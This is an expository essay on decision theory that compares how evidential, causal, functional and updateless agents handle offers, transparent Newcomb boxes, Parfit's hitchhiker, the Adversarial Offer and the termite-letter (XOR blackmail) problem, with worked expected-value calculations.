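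If you replace P(s | x) with P(s | x, act) in the regrouped sum, the terms still separate. So an EDT agent who conditions on her plan in advance gets the same figures as she does in front of the boxes.

A CDT agent may change her mind without observing anything new. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which she can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She signs if Omega hasn't made its prediction yet, because the contract will cause Omega to expect her to take one box. If Omega is right 99% of the time, signing raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $690,000. After the prediction, she would pay nothing for the contract. An EDT agent never signs, since she will take one box anyway.

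So for CDT, the timing of the plan matters. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who reads your DNA at birth. Any plan you make after that is too late to affect the prediction, so even a CDT agent who plans years ahead takes both boxes. Cooper et al. therefore calculate advance value by conditioning on the plan, as an EDT agent would.

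They also examine a way for a CDT agent to take one box after all. If Omega predicts you by running a simulation that sees the same boxes, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Suppose you give each possibility a probability of 1/2 and care about the real agent's money in both cases. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes Omega to put in the $1,000,000, and if you are the real agent, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is then better by

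0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

On this reading the third condition fails, because the same observation occurs twice.

Cooper and colleagues extend the idea to predictors who don't run exact simulations. They prove that if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with your probabilities of choosing each act, you can always assign beliefs about who you are under which a CDT agent is content to follow the best advance plan. If the behaviour can jump, no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs always works. The agent may also be content with worse plans. In one of their examples, where twins face a prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent would also be content with the plan that has the lowest advance value.

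The dispute changes again if you can look into the opaque box before choosing. The content of the box is then an observation whose probability depends on what you would do after seeing it, so the first condition fails. According to Everitt and colleagues, an EDT agent avoids looking even when it is free, because she knows she would take both boxes once she had seen inside. A CDT agent takes both boxes either way and doesn't care whether she looks.

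### Offers in formal models

The difference between a disputed observation and a disputed act is easy to miss when a problem is told as a story, so several authors have tried to build it into their notation. Few of them discuss offers specifically, but you can work out where an offer would fit in the notation.

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph gives every variable a second node, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of your decision D is your plan, or decision rule, written D̃. Omega's prediction depends on D̃ and not on D, so the graph has no cycles even when you see the prediction before you act.

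You can add an offer as a variable O with an arrow into D, because you see the offer before you decide. The mechanism of O is the protocol. If Omega makes offers without regard to how you would respond, no chain of arrows leads from D̃ to O, and the first condition holds. If Omega screens people by their likely response, there is such a chain.

The graphs also separate two questions that the names of the theories combine. One is whether you condition on your choice, intervene on it physically, or intervene on it "logically", as in FDT. The other is whether you choose an act after updating on what you see, or choose the rule D̃ without updating. MacDermott and colleagues combine the answers into six theories. One of them, updateless CDT, takes one box when both boxes are transparent but still defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code, because neither twin physically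 causes what the other does. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that choosing a rule isn't enough to make you updateless, because if you choose D̃ but still condition on the full box in front of you, you will nearly always do what you would have done by choosing D.

An updateless version of EDT conditions on the whole rule. Conditioning on a single response is harder, as *Conditioning on Conditionals* explains. The agent wants to condition on taking a certain act given her observation, without updating on the observation itself, and it isn't obvious what probabilities this should give her.

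Mechanised graphs are less helpful with the other two conditions. An arrow from D̃ shows that something depends on your rule, but not which of your responses it depends on. You need the probabilities behind the arrow to tell whether Omega is paying you for your response to this observation or to another one. The graphs in the paper also have only one decision node for you, so they don't cover an Omega that asks one person on heads and ten on tails.

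Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, write problems as short programs. Some lines draw a variable at random, and a line that begins with OBSERVE deletes every case in which a given statement is false. For the usual Monty Hall problem, the program draws the car's position, then the host's door, and then observes that the host opened the left door. For the version with the banana peel, it only observes that the car isn't behind the left door. To include an offer, you draw it according to the protocol and then observe that it was made. You have to write the protocol down to use the language, which would have helped many of the arguments in the previous section.

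The program also reports how much probability remains after the deletions, called the validity. If you observe only the offer, the validity is P(offer), the weight you need to calculate the advance value. An EDT agent rescales the remaining probability to 1 and ignores this weight. This is harmless when the weight is the same for every plan, but it loses information when your response affects whether you get the offer.

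For Newcomb's problem, the program draws the prediction and the choice independently and then observes that they match. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) had already modelled the problem this way in diagrams. With $1 in the sure box, $10 in the other and Omega right 80% of the time, taking one box is worth $8 and taking both is worth $3. But nobody in the problem sees that the prediction matches the choice. The language uses the same command for an offer you have received and for an assumption about Omega's accuracy, so the validity is no longer simply the chance of an offer. The language also has no operation like do(A), so you can't use it to state CDT's side of the argument.

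*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does include interventions. Sjölander writes each variable as a function of its causes and an independent random term, and adds one variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for her beliefs. He then asks what the average payoff would be if a policy-maker made everyone follow a given theory. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if people's beliefs are correct and their theory affects their payoff only through what they do. In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails, because the theory also influences the prediction.

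Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the chance that Omega predicts "both boxes" when you switch everyone from EDT to CDT. CDT then does better if

Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If Omega is right 99% of the time about followers of either theory, Δ is 0.98, and EDT wins easily. CDT wins if Omega relies on things like age and education, which don't change when people adopt a new theory.

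This is close to a comparison of advance values, because the policy-maker chooses the theory before Omega predicts anything. But everyone in Sjölander's model faces the boxes, and nobody sees anything informative before choosing. To study offers, you would have to add a variable for them, with an arrow from the decision theory if Omega screens people, and average over everyone, including those who got no offer. He limits the paper to single yes-or-no decisions and leaves longer sequences to future work.

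Everitt and colleagues do cover sequences. Their agent alternates between acting and receiving "percepts", and a hidden state influences both. An offer is one of these percepts. They find that EDT has two versions in this setting. In the action-conditioned version, you treat only your next act as evidence, while in the policy-conditioned version you treat everything you plan to do as evidence, including acts in situations that may never arise.

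In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of having it. You can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or you can skip the doctor and perhaps meet a kitten later. A policy-conditioned agent reflects that she wouldn't pet the kitten, takes this as evidence that she is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-conditioned agent goes to the doctor, because her decision about the kitten isn't evidence for her until she makes it. The distinction makes no difference for CDT, since a CDT agent never treats her own acts as evidence about the hidden state.

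So only a policy-conditioned agent can treat her plan to refuse an offer as evidence about whether it will come. Once the offer comes, both kinds of agent update on it, so neither is updateless. Everitt and colleagues also admit that their model ignores the logical link between an agent and a copy of her source code.

If a policy-conditioned agent can adopt only plans that she would still want to carry out when the time came, she usually can't make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Once it is raining, she would rather do something sensible. The same restriction prevents her from keeping an unwelcome offer away by planning a response that she would regret once she had the offer.

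## Offers that depend on how you are predicted to respond

A welcome offer can also depend on a response you would rather not make when the time comes. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, you are dying in a desert when a driver stops. She will take you to town if she believes you will withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She can't force you to pay, but if you say you will, she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Yudkowsky and Soares put the loss from being left to die at $1,000,000. If you reach town, should you pay?

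Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver has an understandable motive, which Omega rarely has. She is selfish and doesn't want the bother of taking you to small claims court.

### What reaching town tells you

Once you are in town, you know the driver predicted that you would pay, because she brings only people she expects to pay. Your arrival is also evidence that you will pay. If half of all stranded travellers would pay, and the driver judges 99% of each group correctly, then 99% of the people who reach town will pay.

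To find the advance value of each plan, let q be the driver's accuracy and count a free ride as zero:

Pay: q × (−$1,000) + (1 − q) × (−$1,000,000)

Refuse: q × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − q) × $0

| Driver's accuracy | Plan to pay | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |
| 70% | −$300,700 | −$700,000 |
| 90% | −$100,900 | −$900,000 |
| 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |

Paying is the better plan whenever q is above about 50.03%, so the driver only has to predict slightly better than chance. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) also gets an expected −$700,000 for refusing, using a driver who errs 30% of the time.

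EDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay once they are in town. Given that she is in town, the EDT agent values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at $0. Refusing would be evidence that the driver misjudged her, but it can't be evidence that she is still in the desert. The CDT agent assigns the same values because paying now can't cause a ride that is already over.

Nearly all of the gap between −$10,990 and −$990,000 comes from the chance of reaching town, which is 99% for someone who would pay and 1% for someone who wouldn't. Both agents leave this chance out of their calculation because they have already updated on being in town. The probability of that observation depends on the plan, so the first condition for updating to agree with planning fails.

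Both agents can foresee all this while they are still in the desert. Neither can honestly say that she will pay, so the driver leaves them there. Either would gladly sign a binding contract if the driver had one. A UDT agent pays, because paying belongs to the best plan. An FDT agent pays because, if her procedure returned "refuse" in town, the driver would probably have left her behind. (Most people would pay out of honesty or gratitude, so the problem assumes that you care only about your life and your money.)

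### When you can see the money

Adding $1,001,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes gives the payoffs of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Being left in the desert becomes $1,000, a ride you pay for $1,000,000, and a free ride $1,001,000. At 99% accuracy, the advance values become $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as before. The second box is full only if Omega expected you to take it alone on seeing it full, so you learn the prediction from seeing a full box, just as the hitchhiker learns it from reaching town.

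Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the wording makes the visible cash vivid in one story and death vivid in the other, and because refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This is reasonable, but it gives us as much reason to distrust the intuition that you should pay the driver as the intuition that you should take both boxes.

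Omega's record is also harder to check when the boxes are transparent. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, everyone who has seen a full box has taken only that box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, presumably because they were sure they would have left the thousand behind. According to Arbital, they are probably wrong about themselves, but nobody can test what they would have done. The driver likewise never finds out whether the people she left in the desert would have paid.

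You can learn about more than yourself from a full box. Suppose you have until the end of the day to choose, and you resolve to take one box if the stock market rises today and both if it falls. Omega can predict your choice only by predicting the market. If the market is equally likely to rise or fall and Omega is right 99% of the time, a full box means a 99% chance of a rise, so you can buy shares. Arbital credits this trick to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, and notes that the forecast could easily be worth more than the million. If you see an empty box, you can bet on a fall, but only if your trades don't move the market and you would have made the same resolution on seeing a full one.

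### Paying not to look

An EDT agent will pay to avoid seeing into the opaque box before she chooses. Isaacs and Levinstein show this with a problem called Optional Newcomb. The boxes are the usual ones, but before you choose, the experimenters say they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless you pay them $1. The predictor foresees both whether you will pay and how many boxes you will take.

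If an EDT agent pays $1 to avoid seeing what is in the boxes, she will take one box, and with a 99% accurate predictor she expects $990,000 − $1 = $989,999. If she doesn't pay, she will see the contents and take both boxes whatever they contain, so she expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent pays nothing. An FDT agent also pays nothing, because she would still take one box after seeing the money.

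Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT, but they don't think this is its worst result. When you pay, you can foresee that your later self will choose badly by your present standards. You would rather commit yourself for free, but since you can't, a dollar is a small price for preventing the mistake.

They contrast this with a case of their own in which the payment prevents nothing. Kidnappers toss a coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time on tails and 10% of the time on heads, and otherwise green. After a red light, John can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He then forgets the round, and he knows that he always decides the same way. If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light in front of him may be one that he rigged himself, so it is weaker evidence and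 the chance is somewhere between 50% and 90%. An EDT agent therefore pays, though the coin has already landed and all he gets for his dollar is a less alarming light. (Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that these figures depend on a disputed view of how to update after memory loss.)

Others are more critical of how EDT handles Optional Newcomb. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and that EDT, unlike CDT, breaks this rule. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an EDT agent can expect to be worse off for learning more about her surroundings. They say that if she expects some information to mislead her, she should be able to disregard it.

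Two-boxers draw the opposite lesson from the same behaviour. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene, and for $500 you can find out which variant you have. The philosopher John Pollock argued that you should take both boxes whatever the test shows, so you should take both without paying for the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that you face different problems before and after the test, because your choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains once you know your variant. He says that assuming this difference doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is wrong.

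### A debtor who wants to keep his money

If you know why someone made you an offer, you can infer from it what is in a closed box. In *Conditional offers and low priors*, a forum post, you win a lawsuit against a business rival and the court orders him to pay you $10,000. He arrives with two boxes. One holds the $10,000. The other is opaque, and he says he put a million dollars in it if and only if he believed you would decline the $10,000. Brain scans confirm that he isn't lying.

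The post argues that you should take both boxes. Someone who wants to keep his money would make this offer only to people he expects to take both, and his rule is to leave the opaque box empty for them. He can therefore tell the truth about his rule and never pay out the million dollars. P(full | offer) is 0 whatever you do, so taking both boxes gets you $10,000 and taking only the opaque box gets you nothing.

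Only people the debtor misjudged leave with nothing. If he correctly identifies 99% of those who would take one box, he approaches only 1% of them and pays the others what he owes. Being disposed to take one box then costs you $100 on average, so a debtor who predicts well does little harm to one-boxers.

How sure do you have to be that the debtor is selfish? Let m be the probability that he doesn't care about money, in which case he makes the offer to everyone and fills the box according to his prediction. Assume he is right 99% of the time about everyone. For someone who takes one box,

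P(full | offer, take one) = 0.99m / (m + 0.01(1 − m)).

If m is 1%, this comes to about 50%, because a selfish debtor would almost certainly have avoided such a person. An EDT agent then values taking one box at about $497,000 and taking both at about $10,100. She prefers one box as long as m is above about 1 in 9,800. If the debtor is right only 60% of the time, which is more realistic for a business rival, the threshold rises to about 1.2%. The post compares the offer to an email from a Nigerian prince who promises millions for a fee. A sensible estimate of m for an offer like that is probably below both thresholds.

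The post presents this as a problem for one-boxing, but commenters disagreed. One wrote that a problem that looks like Newcomb's but has different conditions will unsurprisingly have a different outcome. Another pointed out that in Newcomb's problem you have strong reason to believe that Omega is honest and that you will probably get the large sum if you take one box. They are right, because the case for one-boxing requires P(full | take one) to be high, and the debtor's way of choosing whom to approach makes it zero. The post concedes this when it says that taking one box is better if Omega doesn't care about money. The example does show that to solve a Newcomb problem, you need to know who gets the offer as well as the rule for filling the boxes.

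### How people come to face the boxes

Most accounts of Newcomb's problem don't say who gets the offer. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) includes a rule for selecting participants among the conditions that a genuine Newcomb problem must meet. The organisers may draw participants from a limited group, such as people between 15 and 75, but they mustn't exclude everyone who would end up making one of the two choices, or everyone inclined to think carefully. The debtor breaks this condition because he tries to exclude all one-boxers.

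Neal also requires that, given your choice, nothing else you know should change your probability that the prediction was correct. That probability has to equal the predictor's known accuracy, whether you take one box or two. Anyone who gets the debtor's offer and understands his motive knows that his prediction is right if she takes both boxes and wrong if she takes one.

Neal shows how easily this condition can fail even when the selection is fair. He wants a predictor that someone could build today, so his sorts people into categories and uses data on how often people in each category take one box. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do. The predictor can be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers if it makes some of its predictions at random. The highest equal accuracy it can reach is 77%, by always predicting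 "one box" for the smaller category and doing so 13.9% of the time for the larger one.

If you don't know your category, your choice is evidence about it, and the predictor has a 77% chance of being right about you whichever choice you make. An EDT agent then values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000. If you know your category and the predictor's method, your choice gives you no further evidence about whether the box is full. The box is certain to be full if you are in the smaller category and has a 13.9% chance of being full if you are in the larger one, so EDT and CDT agents alike take both boxes.

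Neal finds this mistake in a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour taking one box. An oracle who is right 99% of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes while her fellow students nod, and finds the opaque box empty. But she knew what the oracle had asked and what philosophy students usually do, so she could work out before choosing that the box was empty, which according to Neal makes the boxes in effect transparent.

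A predictor can avoid this by keeping its categories secret or by choosing people who know little about how others like them behave. Neal illustrates this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor predicts that everyone will do what most people in the population would do. A class of students who all know one another would be a bad population. He suggests something like Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the last week.

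Suppose you are one of these Canadians, and you know that 80% of them make the same choice but not which choice it is. At first you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you see yourself as typical, taking one box raises your probability that it is full to 80%, so an EDT agent takes one box. But the opaque box is either full for everybody or empty for everybody, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

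Neal extends this to the standard problem and concludes that you should take both boxes whenever the predictor relies on categories. Committed one-boxers probably won't accept this step, because when a predictor makes separate predictions for different people, one-boxers end up with more money on average. But Neal also thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating your thoughts. You might then be the simulation, and in that case he recommends taking one box, even for a CDT agent.

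### The Adversarial Offer

Just as the debtor avoids people whose response would cost him money, a seller can look for people whose response will make her money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe such a seller in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. She has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 into each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy. You both believe that her prediction is right with probability 75%, and you have no coin or other random device that she can't predict.

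Whichever box you buy, there is only a 25% chance that she failed to foresee it and put money there. On average you get

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

EDT, FDT and UDT agents therefore buy nothing.

A CDT agent does buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he decides, that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Box 1 holds money unless she expected him to buy it, and the same goes for box 2, so

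P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For that box, he calculates an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he treats his choice as evidence like any other and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. He could have foreseen that he would regret buying it, which seems to conflict with Arntzenius's claim that CDT agents avoid regrets they can foresee.

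Updating on the offer wouldn't have protected the buyer. Suppose he learns that the seller approaches only people she expects to buy. Then p₀ is 0, but the other two probabilities still add up to 1, so one box still looks worth at least $1.50. He could see that buying is a bad deal from P(money | offer, act), which depends on the box he chooses, but a CDT agent doesn't use that probability to choose. This makes him easier to exploit than someone who is offered a bet by an informed bettor and can protect himself by asking why he got the offer.

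The seller gains $0.25 per sale on average, and she loses nothing if nobody buys, because she keeps what is in the boxes. So she has good reason to seek out CDT buyers. Nobody has such a reason in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent may leave with less than an EDT agent, but he expects the opaque box to be empty, so he would never pay more than $1,000 to play.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate either. Once she knows that a buyer will take one of the boxes, a random guess is right half the time. With slightly better accuracy, 1/2 + ε, she profits by replacing the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The CDT buyer would expect to gain at least 5 cents, while she would make 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, in which most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online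 program had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer then change the example so that the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing it only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether he will pay, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

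He could refuse to pay on Monday, buy nothing on Tuesday and lose nothing. But he follows CDT and knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday. On Monday he forecasts that purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he prefers to pay $0.20. The seller would prefer him to refuse, since she expects to make $0.25 from him on Tuesday. Even an EDT agent would pay on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday.

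A Dutch book is a series of deals that guarantees a loss, and many philosophers regard falling for one as a sign of irrationality. In a fair Dutch book, the seller can't know more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that their seller doesn't need to, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller need never look inside.

A CDT agent might also say that her view of a choice naturally changes with time. In Newcomb's problem, for example, she would commit to one box before the prediction but not after it. EDT agents can't object to this, since they change their minds in the same way when they see into a transparent box. But in both cases, something happens between the two decisions that explains the change. Between Monday and Tuesday, no new prediction is made and the buyer learns nothing new about the old one. The only difference is that on Tuesday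 he sees the purchase as a choice rather than an event to forecast.

### Replies for CDT

The buyer's simplest defence is to pick a box by tossing a coin. If the seller can't foresee the result, she predicts his choice correctly half the time and he gains $0.50 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that ordinary CDT never requires the buyer to toss a coin. A CDT agent is willing to toss one only when the two boxes look equally good, and even then he may break the tie in some predictable way, such as alphabetical order. An extra cent in one box might be enough to remove the tie. They add that some buyers can't randomise at all, such as a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has read. They also imagine a seller who watches for coin tosses and empties both boxes when she sees one. Tossing a coin then causes a loss, so the CDT agent decides without one and is predictable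 again.

A seller who makes money from predictable customers has an obvious motive to punish people for tossing coins. Omega has no such motive, yet in Nozick's original paper the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal calls that restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

Another defence adds a requirement called ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT's standards once you know you are going to make it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, but none of the three options in the Adversarial Offer is. If you know you will buy one of the boxes, the money is probably in the other, so buying the other looks better. If you know you will buy nothing, there is probably money in both boxes, so buying one looks better.

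With an unpredictable coin, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer then change the case again, so that the seller fills neither box if she expects the buyer to randomise. A buyer who knows he will toss a coin now thinks both boxes are probably empty and would rather buy nothing, so once more no option is ratifiable. A defender of ratifiability could insist that a buyer can always hide that he is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the defender might as well say Newcomb problems are impossible.

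In *More troublesome sequential choices*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends a version of CDT close to this one. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer go wrong by evaluating the options with the probabilities the buyer had before deliberating. In Schwarz's version, an option must maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. The buyer then can't rationally settle on either box, or on buying nothing, and so should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than the EDT agents, who buy nothing. The buyer also has no reason to pay the $0.20.

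But the seller may foresee how your indecision will end. Schwarz accepts that there is then no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box. That would solve the problem, but he doesn't derive it from his theory. He can also understand the view that rationality gives no guidance here, so that no option is permitted and none is forbidden. In that case, it is acceptable to pay $0.20 on Monday if you know you are inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

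Schwarz's view is a good answer to the charge that CDT recommends a certain loss, because it implies that CDT never recommends buying a box. It is less helpful to a buyer who wants advice and knows that the seller can predict him. Most people are somewhat predictable, and Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that also works for them.

One possible repair is for a CDT agent to follow the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. Buying nothing is a better plan than paying $0.20, so he avoids the certain loss. But this doesn't help when the seller offers him the boxes without an earlier choice on Monday. It also makes his choices depend on irrelevant history. Suppose that, the day before a Newcomb predictor examined him, he decided whether to eat a peppermint. That decision gave him an earlier moment at which to form a plan, so he should now take one box, whereas he should take both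 if he never faced it.

The other repair is to stop assigning each box a single probability. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by its worst case. Each box then looks like a bad buy, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because on every distribution that leaves him $1,000 richer than taking only one. The drawback is that his later choices can conflict with his plans even when nobody is predicting him, as can happen to anyone who judges options by their worst case.

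## The termite letter: an offer that depends on the world and on your response

The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and the seller in the Adversarial Offer decide what to do by predicting how you will respond. In a problem that most writers call XOR blackmail, the predictor also looks at the state of the world. CDT and FDT agents make the same choice in this problem, and only EDT agents choose differently.

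Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) and called it Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code sends it a message asking for $100 million. Yudkowsky and Soares later replaced the scandal with termites. The "XOR" in "XOR Blackmail" is short for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. The word "blackmail" fits less well because the predictor doesn't threaten anyone, so some people call the problem the termite dilemma instead.

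You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She also predicts whether you would pay her $1,000 if you got a letter from her asking for it. She sends the letter in only two cases:

- you have no termites, and she predicts that you will pay;
- you have termites, and she predicts that you will refuse.

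The letter states this rule but not which case applies to you. Whether you pay has no effect on whether you have termites. Should you pay if you get the letter?

### Who gets the letter

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. Then a person who would pay gets the letter only if her house has no termites, and a person who would refuse gets it only if her house has them.

| | Someone who would pay | Someone who would refuse |
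|---|---|---|
| Termites and a letter | impossible | possible |
| Termites and no letter | possible | impossible |
| No termites and a letter | possible | impossible |
| No termites and no letter | impossible | possible |

If 1% of houses have termites, the two plans cost, on average and in advance,

Pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

Termites cost $10,000 on average under either plan. Someone who plans to pay also expects to give the predictor $990. The gap between the plans is much wider in Soares and Fallenstein's version, where the plan to pay costs $100.2 million on average and the plan to refuse costs $0.6 million.

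Now suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there are termites. The table shows what happens to 10,000 people of each kind.

| | Termites, letter | No termites, letter | Termites, no letter | No termites, no letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 payers | 1 | 9,801 | 99 | 99 |
| 10,000 refusers | 99 | 99 | 1 | 9,801 |

Each group has 100 infested houses, but 9,802 of the payers get a letter, compared with 198 of the refusers. The advance cost of paying falls slightly, to $10,980.20, because the predictor fails to ask some payers for money. The advance cost of refusing stays at $10,000.

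The letter is good news for a payer and bad news for a refuser. A payer who doesn't get one has a 50% chance of termites.

### Why an EDT agent pays

An EDT agent who holds the letter looks at the people who hold one and do what she is considering. Of the 9,802 payers with a letter, one has termites. Of the 198 refusers with a letter, 99 do. So

P(termites | letter, pay) = 1/9,802 ≈ 0.0001

P(termites | letter, refuse) = 99/198 = 0.5.

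Paying therefore comes with an expected loss of about $1,102, which is the $1,000 payment plus $102 for the remaining risk of termites. Refusing comes with an expected loss of $500,000. She pays, and at these stakes she would pay if the predictor were right more than about 51.3% of the time.

The letter alone may not be evidence about termites. If she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse, the predictor was as likely to send the letter if her house had termites as if it didn't, so P(termites | letter) stays at the prior of 1%. In that case, the letter is evidence about her house only when combined with her response.

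The day before the letter arrived, the same agent would have preferred to refuse. Melas Kyriazi's lecture notes, *XOR Blackmail* (2023), calculate the value of paying and refusing before and after the letter, assuming a 10% chance of termites, a loss of 100 if there are termites, and a payment of 10. Before any letter arrives, planning to pay is worth −19 and planning to refuse is worth −10. Once the letter has arrived, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth −100.

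The reversal occurs because the chance of getting a letter depends on the plan, so updating and planning can come apart. With the figures used here, the full costs are

Pay: 0.9802 × $1,102 + 0.0198 × $500,000 ≈ $10,980

Refuse: 0.0198 × $500,000 + 0.9802 × $102 ≈ $10,000,

where the first term in each line is for getting a letter and the second for not getting one. An EDT agent with the letter in her hand compares $1,102 with $500,000. She leaves out the weights in front of them, as well as the $500,000 that a payer can expect to lose when no letter comes.

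If she could foresee this, she would pay a friend up to $980 to burn the letter before she read it, much as she would pay not to see into the opaque box in Optional Newcomb.

### Why CDT and FDT agents refuse

A CDT agent also updates on the letter. Call her resulting probability of termites p. She then asks what paying would cause. Levinstein and Soares draw the problem as a causal graph in which the infestation influences the letter and the letter influences the payment, with no arrow leading back. If you intervene on the payment, the infestation therefore stays as it was:

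P(termites | letter, do(pay)) = P(termites | letter, do(refuse)) = p.

So paying costs p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 and refusing costs p × $1,000,000. Refusing is $1,000 cheaper whatever p is.

She still needs p, her probability of having termites, to decide whether to call an exterminator. Once she realises that she is going to refuse to pay, she should raise it to 50%, because half of the refusers who get a letter have termites. So she keeps her $1,000 and, warned by the letter, makes the call.

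An FDT agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure, given the letter, returned "pay" or "refuse", without holding the letter's arrival fixed. The prediction depends on that output, so the chance of a letter is 98% for "pay" and 2% for "refuse". The termites don't depend on it, so their probability is 1% either way. Her expected loss is $10,980.20 for "pay" and $10,000 for "refuse", so she refuses. A UDT agent gets the same figures by comparing plans.

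Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who has termites, receives the letter from an infallible predictor and refuses to pay. If asked what would have happened had she paid, a CDT agent would say that she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, but then the infallible predictor would have been wrong. An FDT agent would say that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and wouldn't have written. Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT agent's answer reveals the mistake that makes her lose money in other problems, although it does her no harm here.

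You can separate the two theories by changing what the predictor does. Suppose she plants termites in the houses of people she expects to refuse, and then writes to everyone. The termites now depend on the prediction, so an FDT agent pays. A CDT agent still refuses, because paying can't change whether the house already has termites.

Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a case of real blackmail from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has a program that, once started, will publish a secret about you both unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of you $1,000,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that you will pay. EDT and CDT agents pay once it is running. An FDT agent refuses, because the blackmailer then has no reason to start it. If she wrongly targets refusers 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. With an error rate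 above 0.1%, the FDT agent would pay too.

With an infallible predictor, the choices are:

| What the predictor does | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the termite letter under the original rule | pays | refuses | refuses |
| Plants termites if she expects you to refuse, and writes to everyone | pays | refuses | pays |
| Starts the damaging program only if she expects you to pay | pays | pays | refuses |

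### The case against EDT

Lewis wrote in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that an EDT agent pays for good news instead of good results. The termite letter turns this complaint into an argument:

1. Your willingness to pay has no effect on whether you have termites. The rate is 1% among payers and 1% among refusers.
2. It affects only whether you get a letter.
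3. The predictor does nothing for you in return for the $1,000.
4. So if you pay, you lose $1,000 and gain nothing.
5. EDT tells you to pay, so EDT is wrong.

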